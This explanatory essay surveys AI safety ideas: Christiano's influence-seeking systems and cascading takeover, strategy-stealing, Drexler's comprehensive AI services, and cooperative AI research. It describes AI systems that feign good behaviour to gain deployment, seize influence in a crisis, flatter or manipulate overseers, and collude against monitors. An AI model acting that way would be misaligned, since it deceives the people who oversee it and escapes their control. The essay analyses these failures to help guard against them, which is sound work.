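In the second part of *What failure looks like*, some systems do seek power. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because performing well gets it deployed. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. It might be often, because many goals would lead a system to seek influence and few are close to the intended one. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, and might instil roughly the right goal before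 the system is sophisticated enough to gain from pretending. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem well-behaved, they also reward systems for being good at appearing well-behaved.

At first these systems make themselves useful, with isolated failures such as an automated company that disappears with the money. Later, people depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if much of it failed at once. From then on, an influence-seeking system may gain more from a breakdown than from behaving well. A war or a serious cyberattack causes a few failures, which disrupt other systems until they fail too. Humans are left with a group of powerful AI systems that they can't get rid of, though no single system has to be able to overrule the others.

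A cascade requires several systems by definition, but they don't have to share a goal or agree on a plan. Their incentives only have to change at about the same time. This timing looks like the most fragile part of the story, because a system that acts too soon gives people a warning. Christiano granted that a clear warning might bring a response. He added that if people deal well with the small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

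In both stories, the disaster happens because training favours whatever scores well, which can occur with only one system. Christiano said the worry about influence-seeking applies whether the reasoning takes place in a single computer or across a whole economy, and that in a fast enough takeoff the same basic problems would occur inside one AI lab. The number of systems affects how the disaster unfolds, but a researcher can work on its cause with a single model.

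### Copying a rival's strategy

Even if researchers find a way to train aligned AI, some people will still run misaligned systems, through carelessness or because they don't believe in the danger. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, set out later in 2019, is the condition under which the rest of humanity could live with this. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for.

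The name comes from the theory of games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method as though going second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a sure way to win.

In the AI case, people with aligned systems might control 99 percent of the world's resources and a misaligned AI 1 percent. The people can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group can copy what the AI does. By symmetry, each of the hundred parties can expect 1 percent of the eventual influence, so humans keep 99 percent. They could do even better by working together to shut down the misaligned AI. This doesn't work if the proportions are reversed, because a group with few resources can't copy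 a plan that requires many.

Under this assumption, a researcher can forecast a hundred competing powers and still work on only one model. Each human group needs an AI that serves it and is as good at gaining influence as the misaligned alternative, so anyone who learns how to train one such system has solved the problem for all 99 groups. Equal ability matters because, as Christiano wrote in 2016, if people could stay in control only by handicapping their AI, anyone who dropped the restrictions would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might rapidly overtake the careful majority.

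Alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah interpreted the assumption differently. Hubinger treated it as a test of an individual system, which passes if it is as good at promoting human values as it would be at promoting any others. Shah thought it concerned a contest in which a misaligned AI with little power might somehow beat a larger aligned coalition. Researchers can study Hubinger's version in a laboratory with only one model, but to study Shah's they also need to know something about the other competitors.

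Christiano himself listed many ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that nobody solves alignment. "Build a very intelligent AI" is then an excellent strategy for whatever goals such systems happen to have, and humans can't copy it. People are also physically fragile, so a misaligned AI could threaten to release a plague, and humans might have no comparable threat to make. And unlike an AI with a fixed goal, people are still working out what they want, so someone can persuade them to give up influence.

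Other failures come from people's choices. People who care little about the distant future will spend resources that a more patient AI would save, which Christiano thought might give the AI a one-time advantage. He later said he should probably also have listed the possibility that people hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, argued that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, which a misaligned rival can exploit. Christiano replied that the relevant wish is something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which leaves the strategy to the AI. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier examples of following a user's wishes were far more modest, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Such narrow aims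 make an assistant easier to trust but would do little to help it match a superhuman strategist. Christiano answered that he had meant the modest versions as steps in training, and that the AI people finally deployed would learn from a much more capable overseer. The assumption therefore depended on a training method that did not yet exist.

It also concerns only each party's share of the world. A hundred parties could each keep their 1 percent even if their conflicts had ruined that world. Andrew Critch later disagreed with Christiano about how much of the danger comes from such conflicts.

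### One model and one overseer

In 2018 Christiano defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition involves only two parties, the AI and its operator, and later writers call this kind of alignment single-single. In a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Christiano presented this work as part of the broader project of making AI go well.

The best-known method to come out of this work, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has the same structure. A person looks at two outputs from a model and picks the better one. After many such choices, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each output a score r that predicts them. In the usual version, the probability that the person prefers output A to output B is

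P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, people are predicted to choose A about 88 percent of the time. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce high-scoring outputs. Hundreds of people may supply the comparisons, but the training merges their judgements into one score, as if a single overseer had made them all.

Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In 2025 and 2026, developers still use preference comparisons to shape how their language models answer, although other AI models now make many of the comparisons. They combine this with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

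Human feedback works only while people can tell which output is better. For harder tasks, Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which a human overseer breaks a difficult question into easier ones, passes these to copies of the current model and combines their answers. Together they can answer questions that neither the overseer nor the copies could answer alone. Developers then train a new model to imitate the whole group, and the overseer uses copies of the new model in the next round.

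Thousands of copies may be running at once, but there is one trained model at each stage, and the whole system is meant to serve one person's intentions. Yudkowsky doubted that the process would preserve those intentions, because he expected training for some behaviour to produce a system that mostly shows it but also has odd quirks. He saw no reason to think that a large structure made of such systems would behave as its designers meant. Even this objection is about whether many copies can form one trustworthy assistant, and it does not cover how that assistant should deal with someone else's.

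## Comprehensive AI services: capability spread over many task systems

Iterated amplification combines many copies of a model into one assistant with broad ability. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether broad ability has to belong to a single assistant. Much of the report responds to Bostrom's book. Drexler called his model comprehensive AI services (CAIS), where a service is any task done for a client, which can be a person or another program. In this model, a large collection of systems each perform a limited task. Together they can do whatever people might want from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

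Drexler was already known for his work on nanotechnology, where he had come to favour factory-like manufacturing with atomic precision over tiny self-copying machines. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who commented on the report in 2019, noticed the parallel with CAIS, which replaces a self-improving machine with something more like an industry.

### How better tools make better tools

AI research consists of many separate jobs, such as inventing training methods, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires every skill. Drexler assumed that advances in AI will let machines gradually take over any human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do. By 2017, programs were already searching for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define the search space.

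Each job a machine takes over speeds up automating the rest. This is the same feedback as in Good's intelligence explosion, and Drexler agreed that it could become extremely fast. But the improvement happens across the whole research process, so no system has to rewrite itself. One system designs a network, another trains it and another tests it, and the software they release stays the same until the next version replaces it.

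Services can then spread to every task because making new services is itself a service. A client describes a need, and development systems clarify the request, suggest a design, then build, test and later upgrade the service. The collection doesn't have to do everything at the outset, as long as it can build a system for whatever it can't yet do. For this reason Drexler treated the "comprehensive" in CAIS as equivalent to the "general" in AGI.

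He used self-driving cars to show how such systems would learn. A fleet of N cars gathers a given amount of driving experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car falls to 1/N. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, they collect more than eleven years of non-stop driving every day. A central developer trains the next version of the model on all of this experience, tests it and sends it to every car. The fleet has 100,000 running copies but only one trained model and one developer, so a world of services can have far fewer distinct systems than it appears to.

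### Designing a ventilator

Drexler worked through the case of engineering design, which looks dangerous by the usual standards because the AI has to understand the world, make plans and talk to people. Suppose a hospital wants a cheap portable ventilator. Under his scheme the work might go like this:

1. A conversational system discusses the request with the staff and writes an informal description.
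2. Another system turns the description into specifications, such as a maximum weight and a minimum battery life.
3. Several competing systems propose designs, and simulators score them against the specifications.
4. Critics, built separately from the proposers, look for faults. A model trained to predict human disapproval flags side effects that the staff might not have thought to mention.
5. The staff choose among the surviving designs, which differ in cost and risk.
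6. Reports from hospitals that use the ventilator go to the developers of the design systems, who use them to train the next versions.

None of these systems has the goal of getting ventilators into hospitals by any available means, and none works on improving itself. Drexler expected competition to keep them on task, since a system that spends computing time on anything else will do its job more slowly or at greater cost. He wrote that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is weaker if scheming takes little computing time, because selecting for performance would then not remove Christiano's influence-seeking systems.

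The proposers could also manipulate the staff. Drexler's remedy was to score a proposal on how well it would work if the staff accepted it, regardless of how likely they were to accept it. Suppose an honest proposal is worth 10 if accepted and has a 60 percent chance of acceptance, while a flattering one is worth 8 and has a 90 percent chance. A system trained to maximise expected value will choose the flattering proposal, whose expected value is 7.2 (0.9 × 8), over the honest one, whose expected value is 6 (0.6 × 10). If the score ignores the chance of acceptance, the honest proposal scores higher, 10 to 8. But Drexler recognised that developers compete for customers, who may prefer the flattering system. That competition could restore the incentive that the scoring rule had removed.

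### When a group acts like one agent

Many people in AI safety assumed that a set of highly intelligent systems would in effect act as a single agent. They relied partly on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Drexler replied that these conditions are easy to meet. A system that acts only once satisfies them trivially, because it has no other choices to be inconsistent with. A translation program can draw on vast knowledge of history and chemistry without having any goal beyond translating the current sentence.

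Even if every member of a group maximises something, the group need not. Suppose two rival firms each use an AI service to decide whether to advertise:

| | Firm B doesn't advertise | Firm B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A doesn't advertise** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **Firm A advertises** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Each service earns more for its firm by advertising, whatever the other does, so both firms advertise and earn 2. A single agent that cared about both firms would have chosen the outcome in which each earns 3. Game theorists have known such results for decades. Drexler thought this kind of conflict could even help a client who wants one system to criticise another. He added that a client with several agents available can choose between competitors, an option that disappears if we model them all as a single agent.

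However, Drexler showed only that a group *need not* behave like one maximiser. A reader pointed this out in 2023, adding that he should have shown that CAIS in particular does not. Some groups do behave like one maximiser. If one company buys both firms in the example and scores each service on the firms' combined profit, each service does better by not advertising, and together they make the same choices as a single profit maximiser. The number of independent goals falls from two to one, even if the programs and their number stay the same.

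The argument works for the ventilator because the critics succeed when the proposers fail. It would be much weaker for a corporation that rewarded all its services for the same long-term profit. Drexler warned that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and said there is no clear boundary between agents and other systems. He also thought people might well build money-maximising agents on purpose.

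### What makes collusion hard

Critics are useful only if they don't secretly side with the systems they check. A common objection to using one advanced AI to check another was that they would cooperate against the people in charge. Christiano had remarked in 2015 that this argument seemed to rest on many unstated assumptions. Drexler agreed, and set out conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

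| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector can ruin it |
| The systems share a history and objectives | They have different histories and opposed objectives |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do | Each acts once, mostly unobserved |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

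Engineers have ordinary reasons to choose conditions that make collusion harder. Using several systems to propose designs gives them a better choice, and different critic systems find different faults. A system can start each problem with no memory of earlier ones, so it has no past cooperation to reciprocate. It may also receive only the information its task requires.

In the worst case Drexler considered, superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and decide to cooperate without communicating. He argued that they would also infer that they faced critics with different knowledge and opposing roles, and would conclude that deception was too risky.

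Adding critics helps much less if they tend to miss the same things. Suppose each critic has a 30 percent chance of exposing a deceptive design. The chance that ten independent critics all miss it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent. If the ten are copies of one model with the same blind spot, so that all miss it whenever one does, the chance is still 70 percent. Extra critics also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound designs, ten independent critics will raise at least one objection to about 40 percent of them, and somebody has to judge which objections are right.

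Collusion looks avoidable on Drexler's account, but only with deliberate work. His conditions describe how a careful developer would arrange the systems, but a developer who wants to save money might use one model in every role.

### Who would still build a single agent

Drexler considered two reasons people thought AGI agents were unavoidable. The first was that self-improving AI might turn into such an agent even if nobody wanted it to. Drexler argued that automated research delivers the same improvement without a self-improving system. The second was that an AGI agent would be uniquely valuable. Drexler replied that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single job requires every skill. If services can do all the jobs, there is little practical reason to put every skill into one system, which would be harder to test.

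Drexler still thought somebody would probably build an AGI agent unless actively prevented, because people have long dreamed of AGI and advanced services would make it easier to create. His more important claim is therefore that if powerful services come first, an AGI agent will enter a world that already has systems of similar ability, and it will have no monopoly to exploit.

This order implies little about how many developers there will be. Automated research could remain spread over many groups, as AI research was when Drexler wrote. But if each group used its own private tools and progress accelerated steeply enough, the leader could pull far ahead. Drexler accepted that this could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. CAIS therefore requires many task systems, with any number of running copies, but one company could own them all.

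Drexler's picture of success also differs from Friendly AI, which would hand the world to one AI with the right values. To him, it seemed impossible to define human values in a way that people would generally accept, or to build a system they would trust with such power, and rival states might attack before it could take over. He proposed using advanced services to build defences strong enough that people could live alongside AI systems that don't share their values. Designers would stage contests between simulated attackers and defenders, give the defenders far more resources, and deploy the security systems that won by a wide margin.

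He left open who would run these defences and how the world would agree to them. A worldwide security service able to stop any attacker would nearly meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even if thousands of separate programs provided the service.

### Tools, agents and the cost of waiting for people

The dispute over single agents is older than the report. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a "tool" like a map program, which works out a route and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in a 2016 essay that tools would tend to become agents. He argued that having a person approve every action is slow and expensive, so a trading firm that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't. He also expected agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose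 its own data, calculations and experiments will learn more than one that passively processes whatever it receives.

Drexler accepted the economic argument for fast, tactical decisions such as guiding missiles and trading shares. He thought strategic decisions were different, because quality matters more than speed, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer excellent options. Leaders can approve in advance a plan that includes very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does. As for intelligence, he didn't object to training systems by reinforcement learning, even with curiosity and imagination, because learning to explore doesn't by itself give a system lasting goals. The released product can apply its skills to one bounded task after another.

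The reply about goals seems right to me, and it usefully corrects loose talk about "agents". The reply about strategy is less convincing, because people with the final say can still lose control in practice if they have no time to examine the options. Readers raised a military version of this problem in 2023. If an enemy gains an advantage by automating slightly more of its forces, each side will want to be able to automate everything. They also pointed out that services may satisfy the productive economy but not an individual who wants an AI to make money with almost no supervision.

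Ngo thought Drexler's ideas were important but doubted many of the conclusions. In a 2020 series on AI risk, he used a chief executive's job to show where training for separate tasks might fail. Hiring, choosing a strategy and writing speeches all depend on the situation of the whole company, and the results may take years to appear. Developers can't collect millions of examples of each, so the AI would need to apply general skills learned elsewhere. Drexler had partly answered this in his report, arguing that human organisations already outperform any individual by dividing the work, and that managing specialists requires only a little of what each specialist knows. But firms divide work partly because a person can learn only so much in a lifetime. Drexler expected similar limits to apply to machine learning, which turned out to be one of his weaker predictions.

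Rohin Shah, who wrote a long summary of the report in 2019, considered CAIS more likely than any other single scenario because it extends existing trends, but not more likely than all the alternatives combined. He said that if researchers found one algorithm that could learn everything, services would no longer come first, and somebody would build an AGI agent to gain benefits that services had not yet provided. Another participant replied that generality and goals are separate, so developers could put the same general algorithm inside every service without making any of them more agent-like. Shah mostly agreed, but his point was about what people would have reason to build.

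### What language models changed

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023 Drexler reviewed how each section had held up. He thought the report's general picture still fitted, since people mostly used AI for particular tasks and developers used language models to help train other language models. But he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions.

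He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened one of his arguments. He had claimed that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, but language models had shown that one system could have very broad abilities. He also said that general agents now looked "more directly accessible than previously thought", and that somebody would probably develop them even though services had made them less valuable. A model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a power-seeking person, whether or not it has goals of its own.

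Drexler replied that general ability makes specialisation easier. Developers can adapt one model to many roles by further training or by changing its instructions, and he thought this could also supply the variety needed to prevent collusion. This keeps the division into tasks but makes the systems' independence much less certain, because two roles that differ only in their instructions use the same trained model and may share the same mistakes.

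Developers have since sold the same general models both as assistants and as agents that carry out long tasks, which is closer to what Branwen expected than to Drexler's many task-specific systems. These products still don't match the classic AGI agent, because companies train and release them in fixed versions, as Drexler said they would.

By the time of his review, Drexler had also proposed the open agency model, a more organised version of CAIS. In an open agency, some models generate varied plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and further systems carry it out within a budget and a schedule. Like a well-run institution, an open agency has stable roles and a record of who did what. Drexler thought this model matched current developments better than the loose pool of services in his report. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable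 or safer than an open agency, and he expected the main danger to come from people misusing AI.

### General ability without a general system

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar possibility in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), arguing that general ability might first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. One agent might be good at searching, another at programming and another at managing the rest, and each might have tools or data that the others lack. If they can find one another, delegate work and pay for it, the group may complete tasks that no member could complete alone. Tomašev and colleagues call this "patchwork AGI".

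The mechanism is close to Drexler's, but the patchwork argument leads to a more worrying conclusion. In CAIS, dividing up the work makes AI easier to inspect, because a developer chooses the parts and tests them separately. The agents in a patchwork may belong to different companies and interact in a market that nobody designed as a whole. Each company could test its own agent, find it well short of AGI and release it, yet the agents together could become generally capable without anyone having tested the combination.

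They therefore proposed safeguards for the group as well as for each agent. Their main idea is a "sandbox economy", a market in which agents trade with one another while its operators limit how far the effects spread to the outside economy. The operators could seal the market off completely or let some transactions through under supervision. Market rules would reward safe behaviour, and audit records and reputations would help people trace harm to the agents that caused it. How agents should bargain and keep agreements then becomes a safety question, which researchers in cooperative AI study directly.

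Tomašev and colleagues asked researchers to take patchwork AGI seriously alongside the possibility of a single AGI system, but did not claim it was certain to come first. Patchwork AGI is most likely if agents remain specialised enough to depend on one another. If a single model becomes better than the specialists at searching, programming and managing, the company that owns it can run copies in every role and has much less reason to use anyone else's agents.

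## Cooperative AI: research on how AI systems deal with one another

Suppose two fishing companies share a bay, and each has an AI agent that decides how much to catch. The table shows what each company earns, in millions of dollars:

| | B holds back | B fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| **A fishes heavily** | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

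Fishing heavily pays better whatever the other agent does. It earns 5 million instead of 3 million if the other holds back, and 1 million instead of nothing if the other also fishes heavily. Each agent pursues only its owner's profit, so both fish heavily and each company earns 1 million, although each could have earned 3 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the advertising example that showed why Drexler's services need not act as a single agent, but here the important point is that both owners end up worse off.

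Both agents are aligned in Christiano's sense, because each is trying to do what its owner wants. If the table includes everything the owners care about, better alignment wouldn't help, since an agent that understood its owner perfectly would still fish heavily.

Single-single alignment does not solve this problem, and a research field called cooperative AI formed around it in 2020 and 2021. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a machine and the person it works for. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems, between two or more principals (the people or organisations that agents act for) whose wishes all count. Researchers in the field take those wishes as given and look for ways to make everyone better off.

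### From one owner to many

In June 2020, Andrew Critch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and David Krueger of the University of Montreal published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the first of the field's founding documents to set out this gap at length. The paper describes the use of AI as delegation and classifies it by the number of human stakeholders, then the number of AI systems. A person with one assistant is single/single, a company that runs many different systems is single/multi, a city whose residents share one system is multi/single, and the two fishing companies are multi/multi. An institution can count as one stakeholder if it is organised well enough to act like one person.

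Critch and Krueger thought a single/single world would not last long. Their "multiplicity thesis" holds that soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful system, other people will have reason to seek a share of control or build their own. They described four ways this could happen. Outsiders may demand a say because the system matters so much. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed. The creators may also sell copies, or rival researchers may see what the system can do and reproduce it.

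The thesis is about incentives, so it leaves open whether anyone will act on them in time. If progress is fast enough, a developer can be far ahead again by the time rivals reproduce its system. But only one of the four routes requires rivals to catch up. A developer that sells copies to a hundred customers, or splits into hostile factions, creates several sets of goals from one trained model.

Critch and Krueger left open whether people would manage such a world. As a reason for optimism, they cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed only 14 years after scientists discovered that certain refrigerants damage the ozone layer. As a reason for concern, they cited the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which competing firms' trading algorithms together produced. They also asked readers to imagine that half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster, which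 might greatly speed up science and diplomacy, but also pollution and attempts to seize power. They concluded that it would be wise to work on multi/multi problems before anyone needs the answers, and called this conclusion a value judgement, not a forecast.

The research directions listed in ARCHES show that much of the available work still concerned one system. Of the 29, twelve are single/single and only four are multi/multi.

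### Would aligned AI be enough?

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published in November 2020, Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much they would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He called the scores entirely subjective. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, and research on holding the makers of AI accountable each got 8. Computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, got 7. Preference learning, which includes Christiano's work on human feedback, got 1.

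Critch gave a score of only 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. He expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people. He therefore recommended methods that governments could one day require companies to use, rather than all research involving several agents. A company can easily dismiss a demand for fair or accountable AI if the necessary techniques are ten years away, but much less easily if researchers have already published them.

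Christiano objected in the comments that solving single/single alignment would give people a good way to handle the rest. Firms and governments could use aligned AI just as individuals can, and systems that represent different people could deal with one another through markets and democracies. AI could also help people negotiate and draft agreements. He agreed that institutions needed improvement, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He asked which dangers would remain that technical research could address.

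Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's ability to get what they want doesn't automatically make society healthier. He said a system also has to fit into the society around it, which means outsiders can see what it is doing and check that it is fair. Otherwise people will fight over its actions. By then he thought the largest share of the risk of human extinction came from problems other than AI systems failing to share their users' or makers' objectives.

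Christiano seems to be right about the bay. The owners can see that they are losing money and can sign a contract or ask the government for fishing quotas. Critch's argument is stronger when agents make thousands of deals a second, or when the losses fall on people who have no agent and don't know about the deals. The underlying dispute is about whether courts and governments, with help from AI, can keep up.

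### Why agents that know everything might still fight

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, set out its agenda for preventing conflict between very advanced AI systems. The agenda draws on game theory, machine learning and international relations. The center is concerned about such conflict because it tries to prevent suffering on a cosmic scale, and considers agents that cause suffering deliberately to be among the largest risks of this kind.

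In a comment on the Effective Altruism Foundation version of the agenda, Clifton explained how a war can start even if both sides know all the facts and can divide what they are fighting over. Suppose two powers dispute a territory worth 100 in the long run, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The first power has a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30 percent chance next year, because its rival is growing faster.

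If the first power fights now, it can expect 60 (70 minus 10 in losses from the war), and its rival can expect 20. Both would do better with a permanent 70 to 30 division of the territory. But next year the first power could expect only 20 from a war, so its rival could threaten one and demand most of the territory. If nothing can hold the rival to the original division, the first power has reason to attack while it is still stronger.

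This kind of war happens because the rival cannot make a promise that the other side can believe. Rapid progress in AI would make the problem worse. When doubling times shrink to months, a small difference in growth can reverse the balance of power before anyone has negotiated a treaty, let alone built the means to enforce it. A gradual takeoff with several near-peers could therefore be more prone to such wars than a world where power shifts slowly.

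### Four abilities

Dafoe and colleagues from DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in December 2020. Most of them had a background in multi-agent research. The paper identified four things that help agents cooperate and explained them with small games.

The first is understanding. Suppose two researchers are each choosing between problem C and problem D. One prefers C whatever happens. The other doesn't mind which problem they choose as long as they work together, and gets 1 if they choose the same problem, 0 for working alone on D, and −0.1 for working alone on C. This second researcher should choose C if the chance that the colleague will do so is above about 52 percent. Without knowing anything about the colleague, the second researcher might guess wrong, but one who knows the colleague's preferences will choose C. An AI could learn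 such preferences by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its actions. Alignment researchers use the same technique to learn what an AI's own user wants.

Agents sometimes need to communicate even when they know each other's preferences. For example, two hunters each get 1 point if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2 points, and one who hunts hares gets 0. Both know that hunting the stag together is better, but each should go after it only if the chance that the other will come is at least 55 percent. One hunter can solve this by saying "stag", because a hunter who expects to be believed has reason to go after the stag.

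Communication helps much less when interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Either driver can announce that they will drive straight, but the other can pretend not to have heard.

Commitment is the ability to make promises or threats that others can rely on. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players already know everything relevant, so more discussion doesn't change each player's best choice. But suppose one fishing agent can bind itself to hold back if, and only if, the other does. The other agent then gets 3 if both hold back or 1 if both fish heavily, so it holds back too.

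Software may be able to make this kind of promise more easily than people can. In the simplest version, each owner submits a program that can read the other's code. The program cooperates if the two codes are identical and defects otherwise. If both owners submit this program, each earns 3, and an owner who switches to a different program faces defection and earns at most 1. The scheme is fragile because one extra space in either program's code would make both defect. Dafoe and colleagues cite a 2014 paper on a sturdier version that uses mathematical proofs about what the other program will do. Christiano and Yudkowsky were among its six authors, so researchers who mostly worked on aligning one system had already studied how two might cooperate. Language models are much harder to read than these short programs, so the other side may be unable to check a model's promise and would then have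 little reason to rely on it.

Dafoe and colleagues use the word "institutions" for any rules or habits that change the game, from social customs to courts. For example, a government could fine each company that fishes heavily. If the other company holds back, a fine of 2.5 million reduces the profit from heavy fishing from 5 million to 2.5 million, which is less than the 3 million earned by holding back. If the other company fishes heavily, the fine turns a profit of 1 million into a loss of 1.5 million, which is worse than earning nothing by holding back. Any fine above 2 million makes holding back the better choice whatever the other company does.

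Repeating the game can have a similar effect without a government. Suppose that after each season there is a probability p of another one, and that a company which cheats will never get cooperation again. Cheating gains it 2 million now (5 instead of 3) and costs it 2 million in every later season (1 instead of 3). Since the expected number of later seasons is p/(1 − p), cheating doesn't pay if

2 × p/(1 − p) ≥ 2, which means p ≥ 1/2

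Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, because it copies the other player's last move. An exploiter could cheat in one season, make amends in the next and then cheat again. Over each pair of seasons this earns 5 + 0p, compared with 3 + 3p from steady cooperation, so tit-for-tat deters it only if p is at least 2/3. Reputation works in much the same way among strangers, as long as each new partner can find out how the agent treated earlier ones.

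### When cooperative agents disagree about what is fair

The prisoner's dilemma is easy in one respect, because both sides have an obvious outcome to aim for. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) argues that the usual methods for training cooperative agents fail in many bargaining problems, where several outcomes are efficient and the agents prefer different ones.

For example, two agents might have to choose between a deal that gives the first 9 and the second 3, and a deal that gives each of them 5. One developer has trained its agent to seek the largest total, and the other has trained its agent to seek equal shares. Each rule is a reasonable idea of cooperation, and either would work if both agents followed it, but if each agent insists on its own rule, they can't agree and both get nothing. Two developers can therefore each solve alignment and train a cooperative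 agent, and their customers can still get nothing because the developers didn't agree in advance on what counts as a fair deal.

This suggests that developers will have to do some of the work together. Dafoe and colleagues gave a related reason to begin early. Much cooperation depends on shared vocabularies and customs, and a poor convention will be hard to replace once millions of deployed systems rely on it.

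### Building a field

Dafoe and colleagues thought machine-learning researchers had spent too much effort on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. These games are convenient to study because a player can calculate a strategy that is safe against any opponent, but they give agents no chance to learn to cooperate. Using keywords to classify papers, which is a crude method, Dafoe and colleagues estimated that 10 to 15 percent of machine-learning papers' citations of multi-agent work were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 percent for economics papers.

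In May 2021 Dafoe and several colleagues made the case for cooperative AI research to a wider scientific audience in a *Nature* comment. They also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's prospective trustees included Dafoe and Dario Amodei, the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which used a single cleaning robot as its example. The foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory, led by Vincent Conitzer, that develops game theory for advanced AI agents. The Center on Emerging Risk Research gave the laboratory another $3 million.

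The Cooperative AI Foundation has since attracted larger partners, including ARIA, a British government research agency. Its 2026 *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $1 million for work on the dangers of "millions of interacting agents, built and deployed by many different actors". That description assumes many running copies and many developers. In 2020, Critch and Krueger still had to argue that such a world was likely enough to prepare for.

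### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, is the most detailed account of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact. Not all of its 44 authors endorse every claim. The report divides failures into three kinds according to what the agents want and what people want from the group. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to work together, as when two rescue drones search the same valley and leave the next one unsearched. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate even though people need them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

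Miscoordination can happen between two copies of one model that work for the same owner, so a company that controlled every powerful AI would still face it. Conflict requires at least two sets of goals, which two copies of one model can have if they work for different customers, even if there is only one developer.

The same report lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely. The examples in this table are simple illustrations:

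| Risk factor | How it might cause trouble |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A buyer's agent can't tell whether the seller's agent is hiding a defect, so a sale that would help both falls through |
| Network effects | One agent's false report spreads to thousands of others |
| Selection pressures | Companies keep the agents that win most negotiations, and these turn out to be bullies |
| Destabilising dynamics | Trading agents react to one another's sales until prices collapse |
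| Commitment and trust | Neither side will deliver first, because neither can rely on the other |
| Emergent agency | A group gains an ability or goal that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker divides a forbidden task among several agents, each of which sees only a harmless part |

Several of these can cause harm even if every agent passes its own safety test. Hammond and colleagues point out that errors which are acceptable in one agent may compound across a network. If documents pass through 100 agents, each 99 percent reliable when tested alone, and no agent corrects an earlier mistake, about 63 percent of the documents will end up with at least one mistake.

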